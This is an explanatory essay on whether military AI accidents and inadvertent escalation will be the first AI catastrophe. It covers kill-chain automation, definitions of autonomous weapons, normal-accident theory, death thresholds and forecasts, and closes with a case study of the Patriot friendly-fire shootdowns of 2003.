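# Military AI accidents and crisis escalation as the first AI catastrophe

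## Military AI, accidents and escalation: the background

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that normally takes human perception or judgement, such as reading images, weighing reports or steering a weapon. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group at the Belfer Center, traces American military AI from DART, a program that planned the movement of troops and supplies in the 1990s, to Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to recognise targets in surveillance data. Israel has since used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to produce targets. The paper cites an estimate that world military spending on AI rose from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and is expected to reach $38.8 billion by 2028.

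Some people who study the dangers of AI expect its first large disaster to be a military one. It might be a strike that kills people nobody meant to kill, or a crisis between states that worsens because machines sped it up or gave leaders false information. dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* reports that Robin Geiss, who heads the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned reporters in October 2026 that opaque systems and a faster pace of strikes raise the risk of error, miscalculation and unintended escalation. Judging whether a military disaster is likely to come first requires knowing how a force gets from a sensor reading to an explosion, and who decides along the way.

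### The kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. For targets that turn up during an operation, American doctrine names six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, an enemy might hide a truck-mounted missile launcher near a town. A drone detects something that may be a launcher (find). Analysts work out what it is and where it is (fix) and keep it in view as it moves (track). Staff officers check it against the law of war and their own rules, estimate who else might die, choose a weapon that can reach it in time and ask the commander for a decision (target). A crew fires (engage), and other sensors show whether the launcher was destroyed (assess). For fixed objects such as bridges and headquarters, staffs do much of this work weeks or months ahead and keep the results in lists. This creates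 a risk, because a building's use can change while its entry stays the same.

AI can be used at every step. For finding targets, *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes deep-learning models, programs that learn patterns from large sets of examples, which recognise soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds. Such a model typically attaches a label and a score to a patch of the image, and somebody has to choose the score above which a detection counts. Better training reduces both false alarms and missed launchers, but for a given model, changing this threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

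Fixing and tracking depend on fusion, which combines reports from different sensors into one object on one map. Wood and colleagues give the example of MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir that draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Palantir claims that MetaConstellation also alerts users when conditions they have set are met. According to the Belfer Center group, Ukraine used it to locate Russian troops for long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. Fusion can justify greater confidence, but if two reports come from the same informant and the software treats them as independent, the map shows more certainty than the evidence supports.

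The next step is ranking possible courses of action. Programs that help commanders choose have existed since the 1970s, first as hand-built decision trees and now increasingly as models trained on data. They can generate, compare and rank options. The ranking matters a good deal when time is short, because it determines which options the staff examine closely and which they never reach. Software can also propose which weapon to use against a target by comparing range, flight time, warhead and stocks. This is an old problem in applied mathematics and doesn't require machine learning, but the proposed match is only as good as the target description.

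Terminal guidance can steer a weapon through the last stretch of flight after its operator has lost contact. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the American law and policy site Just Security, gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight path even without a radio signal.

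Assessing the effects of strikes gets less attention than it deserves. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, point out that the data systems used for a strike may also supply the information about its effects, so that commanders infer the outcome instead of observing it. A model that mistook a bus for a launcher could then record that a launcher was destroyed, and the error would increase people's trust in the model.

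### Who selects the target

In many of these uses, the software is a decision-support system that sorts information, proposes targets or recommends actions, while a person formally decides. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by how much of the target selection people leave to the machine. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". This class includes supervised weapons, even though an operator can stop them.

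| System | Who selects the target | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-support system | A person, from what the software sorts or proposes | Formally decides on the strike | MetaConstellation |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator, who picks one target or one specific group | Chooses; the weapon may then home in by itself | Earlier Switchblade 600 drones |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon | Watches, and can break off the attack | Close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles |
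| Autonomous weapon without supervision | The weapon | Activates it | Arguably Israel's Harpy, which seeks out radars |

People often call the second row "human in the loop" and the third "human on the loop". These phrases describe practice only loosely, and the same hardware can move between rows. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each engagement, as Just Security notes. It is also unclear how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group". One of the Pentagon's examples is a particular formation of enemy tanks. If a swarm of drones sent to attack that formation finds twenty minutes later that the tanks have scattered, it is unsettled whether a drone that hunts down a single tank is still attacking a target a person selected.

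The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has left "appropriate" open because the right level varies with the weapon and the setting. Many people believe the rules require a person to approve every shot, and Annett and Giordano write that the directive mandates human involvement in all engagements, but its text does not go that far. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Human-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they fire only at objects, not people, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

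These rules are under revision. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update, and the definitions above come from that version. On 5 June the White House issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews afterwards. In a letter objecting to the pace, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, meaning attacks by a force on its own side or its allies. He also warned that foreign adversaries might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

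The Pentagon also approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, but did not publish it. Bloomberg News reviewed the revision, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV carried the story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The planners foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and write that future war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible, since the planners were describing the future and the official the present, but human monitoring and a human in the loop are different forms of control.

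The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. Its sensors detect signals such as heat, shape or speed, and it attacks when these match a general "target profile". The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Under this definition, a weapon can be autonomous without using AI. The ICRC includes mines, which the American directive leaves out, and certain loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to hit). A weapon does not qualify if it only navigates autonomously or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen.

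Governments have no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, states agreed on the basic elements of a definition in September 2026, ahead of a review conference in Geneva in November. But both the Pentagon and the ICRC exclude decision-support software from their definitions. A program that proposes a thousand buildings as targets for people to approve can therefore shape far more killing than a self-guiding drone, without falling under the rules written for drones. For this reason, *Defining Autonomy*, an article from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

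None of these categories measures the quality of formal approval. Annett and Giordano argue that as systems set the pace and determine what appears first, the person gradually shifts from decision-maker to supervisor. Psychologists call one part of the problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should raise doubt.

### Deliberate harm, accident and escalation

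A military AI accident is killing or damage that an AI system contributed to and that the force using it did not intend. Whether a killing was intended depends on whom the force meant to kill. If a crew strikes a building because its records show a barracks, and the building is a clinic, the crew intended the explosion and the deaths of soldiers, but not the deaths of patients. The patients' deaths are a military AI accident if an AI system contributed to them. When a force uses AI to find people it means to kill, and kills them, the harm is deliberate, whether or not it is lawful.

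The Pentagon uses a similar term, "unintended engagement", which covers force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, and also collateral damage beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. Civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and accepted are therefore not accidents. Cases where a force knows its software makes errors at some rate and uses it anyway are harder to classify, because the force accepted that rate without intending any particular mistake.

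Accidents can happen even when no machine is broken. The department's list of causes of failure includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, coding mistakes, jamming (drowning out a signal), spoofing (feeding a sensor a false signal) and unforeseen battlefield situations. If an enemy tricks a weapon into firing on a bus, the strike is still an accident for the force that fired, even though the enemy acted on purpose.

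Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows because one side's actions affect the other in ways the first did not foresee. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), on how conventional war could turn nuclear, made the idea familiar. For example, bombers that destroy an enemy's radars to clear a path may also disable the system that warns it of a nuclear strike. Its leaders may then fear for their own nuclear weapons, even if every bomb hit its intended target. An accident can start the same process if the other side mistakes it for a deliberate attack. Automated forces that react to each other could go through several rounds of escalation before anyone intervenes, which some writers call a flash war.

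### Accidents without a single fault

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic explanation of why some systems fail even when people do their jobs. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he traced these failures to a combination of two properties. The first is complex interactions, which means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows quickly on the last, with little time to stop and think. When a system has both, small faults that would be harmless separately can combine faster than anyone can understand them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the structure of the system makes them inevitable in the long run, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not prevent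 them, since they add further interactions.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear weapons. He compared it with the more hopeful view that good organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents, through training, backup systems and a strong safety culture. No American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to favour the hopeful view, but Sagan found a long record of near misses. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure on the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, including Volk Field in Wisconsin, where it had been wired wrongly and gave pilots the signal to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove out to stop them.

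Bad wiring at one base was harmless until an alert connected it to armed aircraft, and the alarm that spread the error was itself a safeguard. An error can spread through an AI-assisted kill chain in a similar way. A false detection enters a fused map, a ranking program moves it up the list, an officer with a minute to spare approves it, and the self-guiding weapon that is launched cannot be called back. In the 2026 doctrine, planners expect AI to shorten the time from sensor to shooter, which leaves less time to catch such errors.

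Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued that Perrow's theory can't be tested because nobody has measured complexity or coupling well enough. He also argued that managers at Three Mile Island could have learned from an earlier, similar incident at another plant. Perrow himself thought that most accidents come from the failure of particular components. There is therefore little need to invoke his theory for a military accident that an ordinary fix, such as a corrected record or a second check, would have prevented.

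### Death thresholds and AI's role

Here, "first AI catastrophe" means the first military AI accident, or the first inadvertent escalation to which AI contributed, that kills at least a given number of people. The three thresholds are tens of deaths (10 to 99), hundreds (100 to 999) and thousands (1,000 or more). An event can be the first to reach the lowest threshold without reaching the higher ones. Only people killed directly by the attack or the ensuing fighting count. Several strikes count as one event only if the same error or the same crisis links them. Without this rule, any long war would pass the top threshold once its deaths were added together.

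California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models sets a comparable threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the chance that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. On the scale used here, the friendly-fire deaths from Patriot missiles in 2003 fall below the lowest threshold. The strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children according to Bloomberg, would reach the hundreds if AI contributed.

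How much AI had to do with a death is a question of attribution, and it has three tests of rising difficulty.

- AI was present if the force was using an AI system somewhere in the process that led to the harm. A contract, a manual or an official statement can establish this.
- AI contributed if the system's output, or its guidance of the weapon, fed into the particular act that did the harm. This takes evidence about the case itself, such as logs, recovered software or testimony from the people involved.
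- AI was decisive if the harm would not have happened without it.

Whether a case involved AI at all depends on how one defines AI. Wood and colleagues adopt a definition that includes learning from data, which would exclude hand-written rules such as those in older air-defence and warning computers. The Belfer Center group defines AI as systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, which might include them. Wood and colleagues conclude that people should stop arguing about "AI" and name the system they mean. Cases from before machine learning can still show how crews trust automation, but they are weak evidence about the errors of models that learn.

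Judging whether AI was decisive means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on the alternative chosen. If a ranking program put the clinic, which an old record lists as a barracks, near the top of the list and the staff approved it, AI was present and contributed. Staff working by hand from the same record might have bombed the clinic anyway, in which case the stale record was decisive and AI was not. But if they would have got through only fifty targets that week by hand, and the clinic was number three hundred, the program's speed was decisive even though the program made no error about the building.

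## The argument that military AI will do serious harm first

The case for expecting a military disaster first combines six claims, which different writers stress to different degrees:

1. Many military AI systems help to kill people, so their errors can kill too.
2. Armed forces already use these systems in war.
3. Enemies work to make them fail.
4. War supplies few realistic data for training and testing them.
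5. Rival forces compete on speed, which leaves less time to catch errors.
6. People outside the armed forces can check very little of this.

If all six hold, military AI accidents are likely. The claim that they will come before a civilian disaster also requires a comparison with civilian AI, and the main proponents were asking somewhat different questions.

### What the proponents claim

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made the best-known version of the claim about speed in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). He compared war with stock trading, where programs that trade in microseconds have made markets fall sharply within minutes. Battles have no equivalent of the regulators who can halt trading in a share whose price moves too quickly, so accidents could push a conflict out of control.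 In a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that the kind of war he had described, in which machines set the pace, might take several decades to arrive, which makes it an unlikely source of the first disaster.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, use a far higher threshold in a book chapter on military AI: at least one million deaths across several regions. They doubt that autonomous weapons will reach it soon. The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimated that a swarm able to cause 100,000 casualties might cost $40 million, assuming that each drone costs $100, half of them fail and delivery doubles the cost. Maas and colleagues note that one American Minuteman III missile with its warheads costs $48.5 million, so states that want to kill on that scale already have comparable means. They also doubted that factories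 could make enough armed drones. That argument is much weaker now, because it relied on a 2019 forecast of 2,000 attack drones sold worldwide in a decade. Ukraine alone has since made more than a million drones in a year, though most are small and steered by hand. Maas and colleagues see much more danger in the use of AI in or against nuclear forces and their command systems.

Christian Ruhl wrote Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* in 2022 for philanthropists deciding what to fund. He calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" that makes other disasters more likely, above all war between great powers and nuclear war. They do this by speeding up decisions, encouraging automation bias, adding complexity and feeding military competition. Ruhl thinks campaigners have put too much effort into "killer robots" and a treaty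 to ban them, and too little into these ways a larger war could start.

Shira Cohen's *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a West Point journal, comes closest to asking what will happen first. She describes possible crises involving autonomous weapons, nuclear systems and cyber weapons. In one, taken from the scholar Nathan Leys, a Russian air-defence system near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish aircraft, and Moscow says its automated monitoring may have malfunctioned. Turkey cannot check this and asks for American military help under the NATO treaty. Cohen concludes that nobody can tell which crisis will come first. She considers only military AI, so the article gives no reason to expect a military crisis before a civilian one.

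Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, are more explicit about timing. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they call the regulation of military AI a pressing near-term concern that researchers may neglect if they think mainly about superintelligent machines. However, they compare military AI with a hypothetical future technology, not with the AI already used in cars, hospitals and power grids.

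### Lethal systems already in use

A model that mislabels a photograph in a phone app does little harm, but a similar model that mislabels a roof in a targeting system may lead a crew to bomb the building. This difference is the most solid part of the argument, but it applies to only some military AI. Maas and colleagues quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who expected most military uses to be in areas such as logistics and training. A bad forecast of spare parts is not much more dangerous in an army than in a large company.

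Armed forces already use lethal AI, though mostly as decision-support systems. Denise Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, writes that major powers now rely on such systems in combat, and Project Maven and Israel's targeting software support her claim. Evidence about weapons that select their own targets is harder to interpret. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed systems able to engage targets without an operator. Many such weapons are defensive. Scharre notes that automated air defences date from at least the 1980s, but crews have seldom used the automatic modes in war. In 2021 a United Nations report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted fleeing soldiers in Libya on their own, but the manufacturer replied that an operator must approve every attack.

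In May 2025, the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question on when a member of the G-20 group of large economies would first field lethal AI weapons that work without a human in the loop. The median answer from seventeen people was May 2031. The group was small, and its answer fits badly with the Pentagon's definition, under which autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Read strictly, though, the forecast suggests that the near-term danger lies mostly in software that advises people.

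### Enemies and scarce data

Military AI has to work against enemies who are trying to defeat it, whereas few people try to make self-driving cars crash. Garcia warns that a system that did well in controlled tests may behave unpredictably when an opponent manipulates its inputs, and Cohen notes that an attacker can also corrupt the data from which a model learns. Scharre likewise argues that a force cannot learn from even good test results what the enemy will do, or how the two sides' machines will interact.

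Enemy jamming and deception make military AI failures more likely, but many failures kill nobody. An enemy usually wants a weapon to miss, and jamming a drone so that it falls in an empty field achieves this without causing an accident. Failures are more dangerous when deception sends a weapon towards other people, or when the enemy gains from making a force shoot its allies. Civilian systems also face determined attackers, since criminals and foreign governments already break into banks, hospitals and power companies.

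Data are a more distinctive problem. Carmakers can collect millions of miles of driving on similar roads, but wars are rare and differ in terrain, weapons and tactics. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveys national security practitioners. In its foreword, Philip Reiner and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, write that algorithms fail where the data are dirtiest, the testing falls short and the stakes are highest. Garcia adds that a dataset may over-represent some regions or types of conflict.

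To be 95% confident that a weapon strikes the wrong object less than once in 1,000 engagements, a force needs about 3,000 independent trials without a single such error. All of them must resemble the war in which it will use the weapon. Few forces can stage that many realistic engagements, so they rely heavily on simulation, which can only include situations that somebody anticipated.

Ukraine has eased the shortage of training data for one kind of war. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system, had collected two million hours of drone video since 2022. Such footage can train a model to recognize Russian tanks from above. It is much less useful for recognizing ships in the Pacific or fighters in civilian clothes, and a recording of a strike does not show whether the man killed was a soldier.

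### Speed and secrecy

Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on the pressure for speed. Work asked how a force should respond if its rivals give decisions to machines that decide badly but faster. Cohen sees a related danger in deterrence, since a state may field an immature weapon simply to make its rivals fear it. Matt Lerner, who heads research at Founders Pledge, writes that every incentive of existing institutions pushes towards more autonomy.

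Speed could cause trouble even without autonomous weapons. In a fictional history by three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific in May 2024. Nobody in the story is quite sure what caused the war, but historians are confident that neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. The story has no weight as evidence, but the officers knew how military staffs work, and they thought people could lose control while still formally making the decisions.

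Armed forces are also more cautious than this account of competition suggests. Scharre describes a widespread belief among senior American officers that humans should stay in control, and says militaries often change slowly because they cannot know what works until they fight. Maas and colleagues add other obstacles, such as procurement rules poorly suited to commercial software, and expect that early accidents would reduce enthusiasm. Technology companies compete at least as fiercely and can release a new model to millions of people within days. Competition is therefore little reason to expect the first disaster to be military.

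Secrecy does separate the two. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with nuclear arms control, in which inspectors could tell a banned Soviet SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 that looked the same from the outside, because their neutron signals differed. No comparable instrument can yet show what a trained model will do. The main international commitments on military AI are voluntary, as Garcia points out, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems built exclusively for military use. According to Reiner and Shanahan, the practitioners in the survey agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI. The Pentagon does have an office that oversees operational testing and reports to Congress, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half.

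Weak scrutiny of military AI makes serious accidents more likely, because errors go uncorrected, and it also makes them harder to recognise. Civilian investigators can examine a crashed car and publish their findings, but a military can withhold the logs of a strike. A military system could therefore cause the first AI catastrophe without the public knowing, and a later civilian disaster could be mistaken for the first.

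### The case against

The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that militarising AI is no more worrying in principle than militarising computers or electricity, although particular uses, such as in nuclear operations, could do harm. It also warns that many uses that look harmless could together change war profoundly.

Defenders of current practice point out that commanders remain legally responsible and that armed forces test their weapons. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, and it requires the people who authorise or operate such weapons to use them with care and in line with the law of war. Officers who may face punishment have a reason to ask hard questions, but this safeguard depends on their understanding what the system might do, and opaque software weakens that understanding. Testing is most useful for a weapon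 with a defined task. The directive does not cover the decision-support systems that now shape many more strikes.

A stronger objection is that AI may save civilians. The Economist's *Once were warriors* argues that limited autonomy, combined with systems under human control, may improve precision and allow better split-second analysis than frightened, angry or exhausted people can manage. Human gunners and pilots have killed many civilians, so AI should be judged against their record, which a machine could beat without being perfect.

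Whether better recognition reduces total deaths depends on how a force uses it. Suppose staff working by hand approve 100 strikes a month and get 4% wrong, which is four wrongful strikes. If software halves the error rate to 2% but the staff now approve 300 strikes a month, they make six wrongful strikes. The objection succeeds if the force uses the software to choose the same number of targets more carefully, but accidents can rise along with accuracy if the force uses it to find more targets.

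Most single accidents kill few people. A small drone's charge can kill a handful, and a misdirected missile often hits a vehicle or a house, so the threshold of tens of deaths is much easier to reach than the higher ones. A large bomb on a crowded building can kill hundreds, as the strike on the school in Minab showed, whatever part AI played in it. A single error can also spread through a target list and cause many strikes. To kill thousands, an accident would probably have to start or widen a war, which has become the central concern for Scharre, Ruhl and Maas.

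### Deaths linked to civilian AI

Proponents usually overlook that far more people deal with civilian AI every day than come within range of a military system, so civilian AI could cause more deaths even with a much lower rate of fatal errors. In April 2024 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, closed an almost three-year investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers played an apparent role. Evidence about chatbots comes largely from lawsuits, and there is no comparable official tally. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide, and the company denies that ChatGPT caused it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning.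 This is an estimate of how many vulnerable people use the product, not how many it harmed.

These people died one or two at a time, which may be why people don't call their deaths an AI catastrophe. But the scale set out earlier counts separate strikes as one event if the same error links them. NHTSA traced the Autopilot crashes partly to a shared weakness: the software did too little to keep drivers attentive. If the same rule applies to cars, a civilian product may have reached tens of deaths before any confirmed military case did. Counting only deaths on a single occasion would avoid that conclusion, but it would also mean treating the strikes caused by a faulty target list as many small accidents.

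Whether military AI will do serious harm first depends just as much on what counts as AI. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on false sensor readings. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which used the computerised Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290. The system's data showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, so the software's contribution is debatable. Neither system learned from data. If hand-written automation counts as AI, both military and civilian systems have already been involved in disasters that killed hundreds, and the question is which came first.

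### Forecasts

No forecast or survey appears to estimate the probability that the first serious AI disaster will be military. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closest. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, estimated the chance that an "AI-driven event" would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while members of the public said 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

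The panel most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation by people. This ranking counts against the argument, but the question's wording affects it. A cyberattack that costs $100 billion would qualify without killing anyone, so military systems might have ranked higher if the question had covered only deaths. But "AI-assisted military systems" could include deliberate killing, and limiting the question to accidents might have moved them down. The break-ins by AI agents in July 2026, after the survey closed, might strengthen the case for cyberattacks.

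An older Metaculus question, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, covers malfunctions in every field and requires "at least 100 deaths and/or at least $1B 2021 USD in economic damage". In January 2025, 135 forecasters put the chance at 75%. That forecast is weak evidence about deaths because the financial threshold is so low. An ordinary software error, in an update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion.

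Surveys of experts on larger catastrophes are even less informative about accidents. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported in July that the experts saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the survey used a broad threshold, counting an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts did rank national security among the most vulnerable sectors, according to MIT Sloan, but the weapons examples involved deliberate misuse of AI.

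Most of the practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. Their worry is worth taking seriously because they have direct experience of national security. But the project had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, and its question concerned losing control of highly advanced AI, which is a different danger from a targeting program mistaking a clinic for a barracks.

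## Air defence that shot down friendly aircraft: Patriot in 2003

Air-defence crews have used automated weapons for decades, so their record is a good test of the argument's claim that people short of time will let a machine's error through. The fullest evidence concerns Patriot, an American system that links a radar, a computerised control station and missile launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

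Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence, thought that automatic firing suited a nuclear war but not the crowded lower airspace where Patriot operates. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

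In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for people to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army came out of the war very confident in it. In 1992 Hawley drafted a paper warning against relying on the mode, but he could not persuade the officers and developers responsible.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The software had classified the aircraft partly by its flight path,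 using criteria written to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to match the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

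Two other safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for a broken set. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board called this isolation "autonomous" operation, which does not refer to the firing mode. The crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

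US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed their rules, but it listed eight contributory factors, and five of them concerned Patriot's software, rules, training, communications or codes. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, but tighter criteria or a slower decision to fire would probably have saved it too.

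### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone made the launchers ready again. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts of what happened differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary. One battery mistook the Navy jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake. The agreement made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. The summary did not explain how operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile.

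According to Hawley, the operators were responding to a false track of a ballistic missile, not mistaking the F/A-18 for one. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. Patriot's newer missile switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and this one found the F/A-18 near the false track's expected position. If Hawley is right, the precaution adopted after the first accident helped cause this one, because it gave an order to prepare the same effect as an order to fire.

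Hawley's version explains more, but it is one expert's reading of the evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. Neither Hawley nor the Post states how many seconds the crews had. If interference produced both batteries' tracks, the second report did not independently confirm the first. This is the weakness of fused data described earlier.

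An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Two engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units engaged eleven targets during the invasion: nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths.

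The two judgements are compatible because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so two wrongful engagements amount to one per 20,500 sorties, which looks very accurate. But Patriot had only nine real missiles to engage, so those two errors made up almost a fifth of all engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles under the same conditions, two errors would have been about 0.2% of engagements. The calculation is rough, since Patriot radars could observe the same aircraft many times and the F/A-18 may have been shot down because of a false track, but it shows why a commander cannot judge whether an alarm is real from the machine's error rate alone.

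The Defense Science Board similarly concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

### Training crews to trust the system

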